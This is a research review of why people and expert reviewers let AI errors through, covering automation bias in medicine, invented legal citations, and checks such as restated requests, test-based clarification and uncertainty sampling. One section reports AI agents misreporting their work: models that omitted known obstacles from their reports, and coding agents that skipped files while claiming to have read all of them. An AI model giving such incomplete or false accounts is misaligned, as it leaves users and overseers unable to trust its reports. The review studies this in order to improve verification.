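An experiment that isolated fluency would keep the claims, their length and their stated confidence the same, and vary only how easy they were to read. The colour experiments did this with short statements about cities. Studies of language models have generally changed several things at once.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) comes closest to testing whether answers that are easier to read are more persuasive. It varied how warm an assistant was and whether it tailored its answers to the user's context. Both changes made the answers easier to read, and tailoring also added 21 words on average. But neither readability nor length predicted how far the assistant persuaded people, even among users who had the same kind of assistant. Because readability changed along with warmth and tailoring, the study cannot separate their effects, so it is only modest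 evidence against a large effect of readability.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw an explanation written by a language model accepted more of the AI's answers and were worse at detecting its errors. They did not trust the explanation more than other kinds of supporting information, such as a PDF, but they did trust the AI more. An explanation adds reasons and content as well as fluent prose, so any of these could be responsible.

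Sometimes the content of a wrong answer is enough to persuade people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that participants who saw neither an explanation nor sources agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers probably matched what people already believed. The result is therefore not evidence of a general preference for wrong answers.

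Two observational studies are closer to how people use chatbots. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of data visualisation made charts with ChatGPT. The charts averaged 2.4 design flaws, yet participants rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. In interviews, eight of them linked their trust to how clear the charts looked, and seven to how well ChatGPT followed their instructions. Trusting a model because it seems to follow instructions is a particular problem when it misreads them, because the result can still look like exactly what the user asked for.

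In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written errors pass. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the evaluation forms between rounds, so the study can't show which change was responsible.

People clearly accept wrong answers that look good. The evidence that they do so because the answers are easy to read is much weaker. An answer's length, stated confidence and added reasons, and the reader's prior beliefs, may matter more.

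### Making the wording match the model's confidence

Developers can try to make an answer's wording informative again. Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to begin their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's calculated confidence, the calibration and discrimination gaps narrowed. Participants could then use the wording to judge which answers to doubt, which they had found hard with the models' usual explanations.

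For the customer-table request, a model that assigned a probability of 0.5 to removing duplicates could begin its answer with "I'm not sure which kind of clean-up you meant." But the wording can reflect only the uncertainty in the model's probabilities. If the model assigned a probability near 1 to one reading, its answer would sound confident even to workers who meant another.

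## Why expert reviewers miss errors

Experts also make false acceptances, meaning that they judge a wrong output to be right, because a reviewer needs more than expertise. Before Friday, the office worker could pass the 880-row table to someone better qualified to judge it, such as the company's data analyst. The analyst knows what a good customer table looks like and is probably less swayed by tidy columns, but could still accept a table that is wrong.

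### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the analyst lacks one thing at a time. A different error gets through in each case:

| What the analyst lacks | What gets through |
|---|---|
| The original request and its purpose | The 880-row table, because nobody mentioned that the board wants a count of customers |
| Knowledge of the subject, or somewhere to look it up | Two entries for one company, because the analyst doesn't know that it changed its name |
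| Time | A 975-row table that lists 15 customers twice, because the analyst reads only 50 rows |
| A reason to suspect an error | Almost anything, because the last ten tables were fine and the analyst only glances at this one |

Lack of time makes duplicates especially hard to notice by reading, because the analyst has to see both copies. The chance that a random sample of 50 rows contains both copies of a given customer is 50/975 × 49/974, or about 0.26%. With 15 duplicated customers, the chance that the sample contains at least one complete pair is about 4%.

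An analyst who has only the 880-row table and the original file could not find the error, even with unlimited time. The table is a silent mismatch because it is wrong only for the board's purpose, and the analyst cannot learn that purpose from either file.

Programs can be wrong in the same way. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test using several short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Some were textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule. Others were wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry. One function should call an aircraft in for maintenance when it passes a limit on flight hours or a limit on cycles (roughly, flights), but the planted bug replaces "or" with "and". If the limits are 500 hours and 300 cycles, the faulty code leaves an aircraft with 520 hours and 200 cycles in service, even though it is due for maintenance. The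 code runs and looks sensible, so a reviewer who doesn't know the rule would see no reason to object.

The reviewers in this study were language models. In a panel of four models, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. One of the easier bugs applied a single tax rate where the law has brackets, which a reviewer can suspect from the arithmetic alone. The percentages mean little because each experiment had only five functions, but a human programmer who has never seen the maintenance rule would face the same difficulty, with only the code to go on.

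Even reviewers who have the request sometimes miss errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, student programmers knew what each program was supposed to do, but in ten minutes, with a few simple tests, they missed many of the incorrect ones.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes people who accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them.

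*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. The analyst would make an error of commission by deleting a customer whom the model marked as inactive, although this week's orders include one from that customer. They would make an error of omission by failing to look for duplicates because the model's list of problems didn't include any.

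A reviewer who accepts a wrong output may instead have been short of time, or may have found the text convincing because it read well. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If reviewers check the same advice more carefully when they believe a colleague wrote it, their trust in the system is part of the problem. If they catch more errors when the same claims are clumsily worded, fluent writing contributes to the problem. If they catch more errors when given twice as long, they needed more time. Studies of professionals rarely make all of these comparisons, but some can rule out at least one explanation.

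### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

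| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Fluency is unlikely to explain these results, because the advice was only a category on a scale. The radiologists had the image and the training to read it, but they had no reason to suspect the suggestions, and ten correct ones in a row had given them reason to trust the next.

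That trust was reasonable at first. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a success rate from a few trials by adding one success and one failure to the record. After ten correct suggestions out of ten, the estimated chance that the next one is right is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. A radiologist who expects to be right about 80% of the time alone would do well to defer to such a system. Continuing to defer was a mistake, because only 28 of the next 40 suggestions (70%) were right.

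Someone who accepted all 40 suggestions without looking at the mammograms would have rated 28 correctly. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, an inexperienced radiologist got about 25 right and a very experienced one between 28 and 29. So review by even the very experienced radiologists barely improved on the suggestions, and review by the inexperienced ones made the results worse. Radiologists rejected some of the correct suggestions and still misrated most of the images that came with incorrect ones.

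The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the same people would have done without any suggestion. The review also warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the readers were responding to a simulated product.

A simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals included a baseline without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so some of them would have been right without it. The review also reports that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, but this probably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. A tenfold increase in the odds would take someone from a 50% chance of being right to about 91%.

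The same review reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check independently. Both findings suggest that reviewers rely on the system when they don't know enough themselves, which is also when they are least able to catch its errors.

A model's explanation helps a doctor only if it contains something the doctor can compare with the patient or the scan. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that explanations can help physicians understand and verify the reasons for a diagnosis. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

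#### Advice from language models

Automation bias is not confined to older kinds of medical software, or to advice as simple as a category on a scale. The review of AI use by psychologists cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that a model's fluent prose makes the bias stronger, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

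Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model therefore either rejected much of its good advice or prompted it in ways that didn't produce that advice. Models have improved since then, but the result suggests that simply telling reviewers to be more suspicious might lead them to reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

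The timing of the advice may also matter. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors received suggestions while they were still collecting information and forming their first ideas, and the researchers reported a sign of overreliance. A doctor who hears the model's diagnosis before forming one has no independent opinion to compare it with.

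A trial in real clinics is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors copied the assessments of a chatbot called PreA into their clinical notes. The researchers trained a program to distinguish notes from consultations with and without PreA, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

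This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that doctors caught PreA's errors. If PreA usually reached the same conclusion as the doctor, copying would have been hard to detect. Still, these doctors could question and examine a real patient, which gave them evidence that did not come from the model. The radiologists also had independent evidence, the image itself, so having such evidence does not guarantee that a reviewer will use it.

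### Invented cases in court

The best-known examples of professionals who let a model's errors through are lawyers. Legal arguments often depend on earlier decisions, and language models sometimes invent these, complete with names, dates and quotations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with such inventions. It contained 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

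In the well-documented case of *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers were opposing an airline's attempt to have a passenger's injury claim dismissed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes what happened:

1. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents.
2. They filed a document that cited at least six decisions that did not exist.
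3. The airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations.
4. The two lawyers stood by them at first and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained further false citations.
5. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

The lawyers knew the purpose of the document and had the training to judge a legal argument. At the start they lacked a good source of federal cases and, it seems, did not suspect that ChatGPT might invent them. Automation bias reasonably describes that stage. After the challenge they had good reason to suspect an error, but they went back to ChatGPT, which had made it. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and consciously avoided the truth, so automation bias does not explain the whole case.

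The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* by guestposter (2026) quotes a Guardian report from November about a senior prosecutor in England who cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response shown during an internet search. People searching online may not think of themselves as using a language model, so they may have even less reason to check the answer.

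#### Why the count is not a rate

These cases prove that invented citations can get past trained professionals, but they don't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. The 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of 100,000 such filings, but only about 0.02% of 10 million.

The numerator is uncertain too. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The database therefore omits invented citations that nobody noticed, which are the most complete reviewing failures. The total also includes many non-lawyers. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer.

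Charlotin doesn't consider invented citations a major problem and thinks there are relatively few cases. Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Lawyers may also have become more careful, and some errors may have shifted from invented cases to false descriptions of real ones, which are harder to spot.

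### What helped reviewers catch errors

In every case in the database, a reviewer also caught the error, or at least the court eventually learned of it. Opposing lawyers are often best placed to find it because they know the subject, can look up the decisions, and have a strong motive to find something wrong.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and statements of law. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that an AI tool had reworked the text and that no one had checked the citations before filing. The lawyer's new version removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but still misdescribed the cases. The defendants wrote to the court again to point this out.

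Here the plaintiffs' lawyer had already received a detailed warning and so had reason to suspect an error. The lawyer corrected the quotation marks, the most visible sign of the problem, but not the problem itself. To object, the defendants had to know what the decisions held. Someone who checked only that the cited cases existed could have approved the corrected brief.

Comparing an argument with the decisions it cites would not reveal every legal error. Hicks mentions arguments that quietly hurt the client. Every citation in such an argument may be real and accurately described, and the other side has no reason to complain. To catch the problem, a reviewer needs to know what the client wants, just as the analyst needs to know what the board wants from the customer table.

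Experience helped the radiologists, but even the very experienced group rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong. That was more than twice the share in the inexperienced group. The very experienced radiologists may have been better at reading the images or more willing to trust their own reading over the system's. The figures don't show which, and the difference matters for training, because practice with images would improve their reading, while practice with a fallible system might make them more willing to trust it.

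### When the agent reports on its own work

Reviewers often start with the agent's own account of its work. If that account leaves out a difficulty, the reviewer has less reason to look for its effects. Suppose an agent needs a list of renamed companies to find all the duplicates in a customer table. The list is missing, so the agent removes only the exact duplicates and reports "Duplicates removed." An analyst reviewing the work may know its purpose, understand the data and have enough time to check it, and still not think to ask about name changes.

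OpenAI found omissions of this kind in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026. The models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But in two tests, their responses more often left out obstacles that had blocked the work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, additional instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

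OpenAI's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, refers to "known obstacles", so the omission differs from a silent assumption, which a model can make without identifying a choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception", but an omission alone doesn't prove intent to deceive, since a model that has learned to write confident summaries of finished work might leave out the same facts. The effect of the instructions suggests that the models can report obstacles when told to, which is useful for anyone who runs them outside Codex and must write their own instructions.

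Other companies' agents also leave things out. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do* by NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents by asking them to review collections of code or documents containing planted defects, then comparing each agent's final report with the record of what it had done. In about two-thirds of the runs, the agent did not open some of the files it was supposed to review. In roughly four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

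Out of 100 runs, that makes about 67 incomplete reviews, about 53 of them with no warning. The other 33 runs covered every file. If their reports also mentioned no gaps, a user would receive about 86 reports that looked complete, and about six in ten of those would be incomplete. A report without a warning is therefore very weak evidence that the agent read all the files.

Runs with a misleading report missed the planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file. Part of this difference could be because weaker agents skip more files and also overlook more defects in the files they open. But an agent can hardly find a defect in a file it has not opened, and a reviewer who believes the agent has read the file has little reason to open it. Dividing the task among additional agents (subagents) increased the number of files opened but did not fix the misleading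 reports.

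## Checks that do not rely on how an answer reads

A user who doubts an agent's claim to have read every file can compare the claim with a record of the files it opened. The comparison works however well the agent writes. What a check of this kind can catch depends on what the user compares the answer with:

| Error | Example with the customer table | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the request | It deletes the 120 incomplete rows, but the worker wanted the duplicates gone | The worker, who knows what they meant |
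| A statement is false | Its note says that two customers merged last year, but they didn't | A company register or another outside source |
| The work went wrong | It removes only 25 of the 40 duplicates | A program that counts repeated customers |

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many said they already make the second kind of check, for example by comparing AI output with other online sources. This could expose the invented merger, but not a misread request. Because the survey relies on what people say they do, it can't show how many errors they catch.

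### Restating the request

Before changing the file, the model could restate what it plans to do, but this helps only if the restatement would be wrong under the other readings. If the model writes, "I will delete every row without a phone number, which leaves 880 rows," a worker who wanted the duplicates removed can object. "I will clean up the customer table" is useless as a check, because all 100 workers would agree to it.

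The model's restatement of a request must also match the work. If the model restates the request and then runs code that does something else, the worker has approved a plan that the model didn't follow. One solution is to write the restatement from the code itself. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) describes an early proposal to translate a database query back into ordinary language so that the user could confirm that the query captured their intent.

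*SQLucid* (2024) tested an interface that showed users the query's intermediate results and editable explanations of this kind. In a study with 30 participants, the interface helped people query data faster and more accurately. Because the interface combined several features, the study doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

Other results are less encouraging. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* also cites a comparison in which interactive repair tools were not significantly faster or more accurate than editing the query by hand. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), explanations and examples helped people more with identifying errors than with repairing them, and were more useful to non-experts. One participant called the step-by-step check "very redundant", since most errors were visible at first glance.

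### Listing the assumptions

A list of assumptions covers more than a restatement does. For the customer table, it might include "a row without a phone number is incomplete" and "two rows with the same name are the same customer". The worker can correct either one without rewriting the request.

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues gave 18 people six data questions each. The researchers chose questions on which the AI would make two mistakes unless the user stepped in. One asked for the top-rated Nivea products, and the AI overlooked the brand's several sub-brands. Participants used an ordinary chat tool and two tools that let them edit assumptions. One of these two showed the assumptions step by step, and the other showed them all together.

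In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished when a mistake remained. This happened 13 times with the chat tool, 10 times with the tool that showed the assumptions together and 8 times with the step-by-step tool. The differences were not statistically significant, although a study this small could easily miss a real improvement. Participants found the results easier to check with the two new tools and felt more in control, so a tool that makes checking feel easier may not help people catch many more errors.

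Participants complained that they couldn't edit the chat tool's assumptions, so that tool apparently stated them too. One said that with fixed assumptions they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". The experiment therefore compares editable assumptions with fixed ones, and provides little evidence about how stated assumptions differ from unstated ones.

Readers also have to notice what a list leaves out. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed marketing and sales professionals an AI's account of how it had analysed sales data. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus for finding the most. Participants still missed serious flaws, and noticed explicit errors more often than omissions.

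Virk and Liu then tried two new formats with 18 more people. One divided the account into clear steps, and the other also gave two alternatives for each step. In one task, the AI should have tested prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten people who read the original text had noticed this, compared with eight of the nine who saw only the steps and four of the nine who also saw the alternatives. On four of the eight tasks, though, the group with alternatives found the most flaws.

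Many of the alternatives were statistical methods, which participants had trouble judging. An office worker could more easily judge an alternative such as "keep the rows without phone numbers, which leaves 960", because they can tell whether that result is right for Friday's report.

### Showing answers under rival readings

A model can carry out the alternatives instead of describing them. The office worker would receive three tables, each labelled with its reading and number of rows, and would keep one. Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to do this. They rewarded it for covering more of the valid answers to ambiguous requests and reduced its reward if it added spurious alternatives to clear ones.

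One of their examples is "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The database queries for the two readings differ only by a pair of brackets, which a user could easily overlook. The labels "Budget applies to both genres" and "Budget applies only to thrillers" make the difference obvious.

The method allows up to five readings, and Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may suit requests with more. The limit is easy to exceed. If "clean up" has three readings and "the customer table" could mean this year's copy or last year's, the request has six. Human judges confirmed that the model's readings made sense and that they explained the answers beside them, but the study did not test whether users caught more misreadings.

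### Agreeing on examples before the work starts

A worker who can't easily describe the rule they want may still recognise the right result for a small example. Suppose the model generates a made-up table with three rows: Acme with a phone number, Acme again with the same number, and Birch without one. Its follow-up question is whether Birch should still be there after the clean-up. If the worker says yes, that rules out deleting incomplete rows.

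Asking how many rows should remain would not distinguish the two main readings, because removing the duplicate and removing Birch both leave two rows.

TiCoder, a system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) present in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, chooses such questions automatically:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. Each test states what the program should return for a given input.
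2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The user says whether a correct program should pass the test, or that the test makes no sense.
5. The system discards the programs that conflict with the user's reply, and may then ask about another test.

With one candidate program for each of the three readings of "clean up", the question about Birch splits the programs two to one. Asking whether Acme should still be there would not help choose between them, since all three keep it.

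Fifteen programmers tried three versions of the system. In each task, they had to pick the correct program, if there was one, from five suggestions. They were right 40% of the time when they saw only the suggestions, 84% when they first approved or rejected two tests, and 64% when they had to supply the expected result themselves. The 64% was not significantly better than the result without tests. Approving or rejecting tests also reduced the mental effort participants reported, without making them significantly slower.

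This is strong evidence for such a small study, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told participants exactly what the program should do and chose tests that would eliminate one or two wrong programs. An office worker may be less sure of the goal, and a model's tests may not cover the interpretation that matters.

Users can also answer a test wrongly. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 correctly accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half gave 3. A wrong reply makes the system discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues stress that users need a way to skip a test they are unsure about.

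### Drawing several answers and measuring disagreement

The checks so far need the user's attention every time. A program can instead look for signs that a request needs attention, by sampling several answers from the model:

1. Send the same request several times, each in a new conversation, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. "I removed 40 duplicates" and "Deduplicated, 960 rows left" belong together.
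3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

A common measure is entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers split five, three and two among the three readings of "clean up", the entropy is about 1.49 bits. If all ten agree, it is 0. Grouping answers by meaning is essential, because otherwise ten differently worded answers would have an entropy of 3.32 bits even if they all meant the same thing.

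Disagreement between answers isn't enough to identify its cause. Suppose the worker asks when a customer's company was founded, and the model gives 1987 five times, 1989 three times and 1991 twice. The entropy is again 1.49 bits, but this time the answers differ because the model lacks a fact. The remedy is to look up the date rather than ask the worker what they meant.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) separates the two causes by adding clarifications to the prompt. A model writes several clarified versions of the request, such as "Clean up the customer table by removing duplicates", and the program samples answers to each. It can then split the total:

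total disagreement = disagreement between the clarified versions + average disagreement within each version

The first part estimates ambiguity, because the answers change when the reading changes. The second is mostly ignorance, because the answers still vary after the reading is fixed. In these invented examples, the clarified versions of the first request occur in the proportions 50, 30 and 20:

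| Request | Total | Between versions | Within versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the customer table", which the model does reliably once it knows the reading | 1.49 bits | 1.49 | 0 |
| "When was this company founded?", which the model doesn't know | 1.49 bits | 0 | 1.49 |
| "How many customers joined last year?", with two equally likely meanings of "year" and two equally likely counts for each | 2 bits | 1 | 1 |

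The third request needs both remedies, a question about the year and a more reliable count.

The division is less clear in practice. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) treats the randomness of token selection as a third source of disagreement, separate from ambiguity and gaps in knowledge. It also cites an argument that the usual two-way definitions "contradict each other and lose their meaning" in open-ended, interactive tasks. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) infers the source of uncertainty from the pattern of answers to the original question, without writing clarifications.

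### CIRCLECLAR

A request can have more readings than a particular model can answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only one of the films can give only one answer, although the question is just as ambiguous.

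Their method, CIRCLECLAR, estimates which answers a given model can reach:

1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer, then pool the lists and group answers with the same meaning.
2. For each answer, have the model write a clarified question to which that answer would be the only correct one.
3. Put each clarified question to the model ten times.
4. Keep the answer if it comes back more often than any other and in at least 60% of the replies.
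5. If no answer survives, the model should decline to answer. If one survives, it should give that answer, and if several do, it should ask the user which reading they meant.

Tang and colleagues scored how closely the surviving answers matched those the model could give when someone spelled out each reading. On 100 carefully checked questions with GPT-5.4-mini, CIRCLECLAR scored 74.1 out of 100 and an older method, input clarification ensembling, scored 63.9. With GPT-5.5, the older method scored higher, 77.9 to 68.9. Tang and colleagues had helped the older method by tuning its cut-off to give its best score on each test. Asking GPT-5.5 once for a list of plausible answers scored 68.5, almost as high as CIRCLECLAR, which makes dozens of calls.

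Step 4 removes many invented answers, but it can't add readings missing from the lists in step 1. On the same 100 questions, CIRCLECLAR found an average of only about 68% of the answers that GPT-5.5 could have given.

#### When a model agrees with itself

Like asking twice, sampling many answers gives no warning if the model always chooses the same reading, because the entropy is then 0. More samples help only if the model sometimes chooses another reading. If it does so 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that none of ten answers will use that reading (0.95¹⁰), and an 8% chance that none of 50 will. Asking directly for a list of readings may reveal one that the model never acts on by default. Asking a different model may also reveal it, unless that model has the same default.

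A similar problem affects facts. If the model wrongly believes that a company was founded in 1989, it can return to 1989 every time in step 3, and CIRCLECLAR will keep the answer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are hard to distinguish from knowledge without access to the model's internals.

### Models as reviewers

A model can also read a finished answer and judge whether it is right. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, using trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They measured how well it told right answers from wrong ones with d′ ("d prime"), a measure from research on how people detect faint signals.

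Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how correct each answer seems. The impressions of right answers form one bell curve and those of wrong answers another. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A reviewer who accepts both equally often has a d′ of 0. Unlike an acceptance rate, d′ doesn't improve just because a reviewer becomes stricter about everything.

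Gemma reviewed its own answers to 1,929 questions and three kinds of wrong answer that GPT-4o had written for the same questions:

| Answer under review | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 2% | 5.08 |
| On the topic but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
| Plausible but wrong | 31% | 2.57 |
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |

The reviewer was therefore worst at catching plausible errors, which are the ones users most need help with. The acceptance rates are easier to interpret than the d′ values, because d′ also depends on how the reviewer judged right answers, and few of the planted answers were right.

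Gemma probably scored lower on its own errors partly because they came from harder questions. They came only from questions it had got wrong, whereas the planted errors covered all the questions, most of which it could answer. But a model that reviews its own work will always face this difficulty, since the gaps in knowledge that caused an error also make it harder to recognise. The low score does not have to mean that Gemma favoured its own work, because the prompt called the answer "the candidate's answer" without saying who had written it.

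In the main experiment, Gemma answered 75.5% of about 7,200 questions correctly. When it reviewed those answers, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag about 78 of the 245 wrong ones and about 15 of the right ones. The error rate among the answers it accepted would fall from 24.5% to 18%. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time.

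The experiment tested a fairly small model on short facts, and the model gave a one-letter verdict without written reasoning, so a stronger reviewer could do much better. The experiment did not cover answers to misread requests, which a reviewer is likely to approve if its default reading of the request matches that of the model that wrote the answer.

#### Critics that help people

A critic is a model that points out possible errors and leaves the decision to a person. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that watches a data-analysis agent and warns the user about suspicious steps. In 56% of the warnings, the agent had assumed something about the structure of the data without checking it. With the customer table, for example, the agent might assume that each row is a different customer.

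Fifteen people took part, five in each of three groups. One group saw only the agent's raw logs. Another saw summaries and warnings, and fixed an average of 0.8 flagged problems. The MUSE group saw similar warnings but also had tools for revising the step in question, and fixed an average of 2.8. The difference suggests that people act on a critic's warnings more often when they also have tools to fix the problem.

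They requested seven revisions after warnings about method, such as testing a prediction on only one portion of the data. After warnings about what the data meant, they requested two revisions and asked one question. Warnings about meaning are more likely to indicate a misreading, but a user who doesn't know whether each row is a different customer may not know what to do with them.

The counts do not show how many of the warnings were correct, so some users may have been right to ignore them. As the underlying model improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the warnings. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, it raises eight correct warnings and nine false alarms. If only two are wrong, it raises fewer than two correct warnings and about ten false alarms. A user who finds that most warnings are mistaken has good reason to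 stop reading them, and may then miss the few correct ones.

### What the checks cost

| Check | Extra work | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Restated request | The user reads a sentence or two | 30 people used *SQLucid*, which combined it with other features |
| Editable assumptions | The user reads and corrects a list | 18 people, in the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues |
| Answers under rival readings | The model does the job several times and the user picks a result | Saparina and Lapata had people judge the readings, but did not measure whether users caught errors |
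| Tests agreed in advance | The user answers a few yes-or-no questions | 15 programmers, in the study by Fakhoury and colleagues |
| CIRCLECLAR | 39 model calls for three candidate answers, plus those for grouping | Tang and colleagues scored it automatically |
| A model as reviewer | One more model call, and time spent on false alarms | Kumaran and colleagues tested only models |
| A critic that issues warnings | A second model runs alongside the agent and the user reads its warnings | 15 people, in the study by Chen and colleagues |

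Clarifying questions have a drawback too, since they make conversations longer. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity cut its wrong assumptions on AmbigQA questions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but lengthened the conversations from 1.9 turns to 4.2.

Users can save a test and reuse it. *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes that the tests users approve in TiCoder remain available to check later versions of the code. The office worker could save the example with Acme and Birch and run it before every monthly report. If an update changed what the model does by default with "clean up", the worker would see that Birch was missing from the three-row example before the model removed any real customer from the table.
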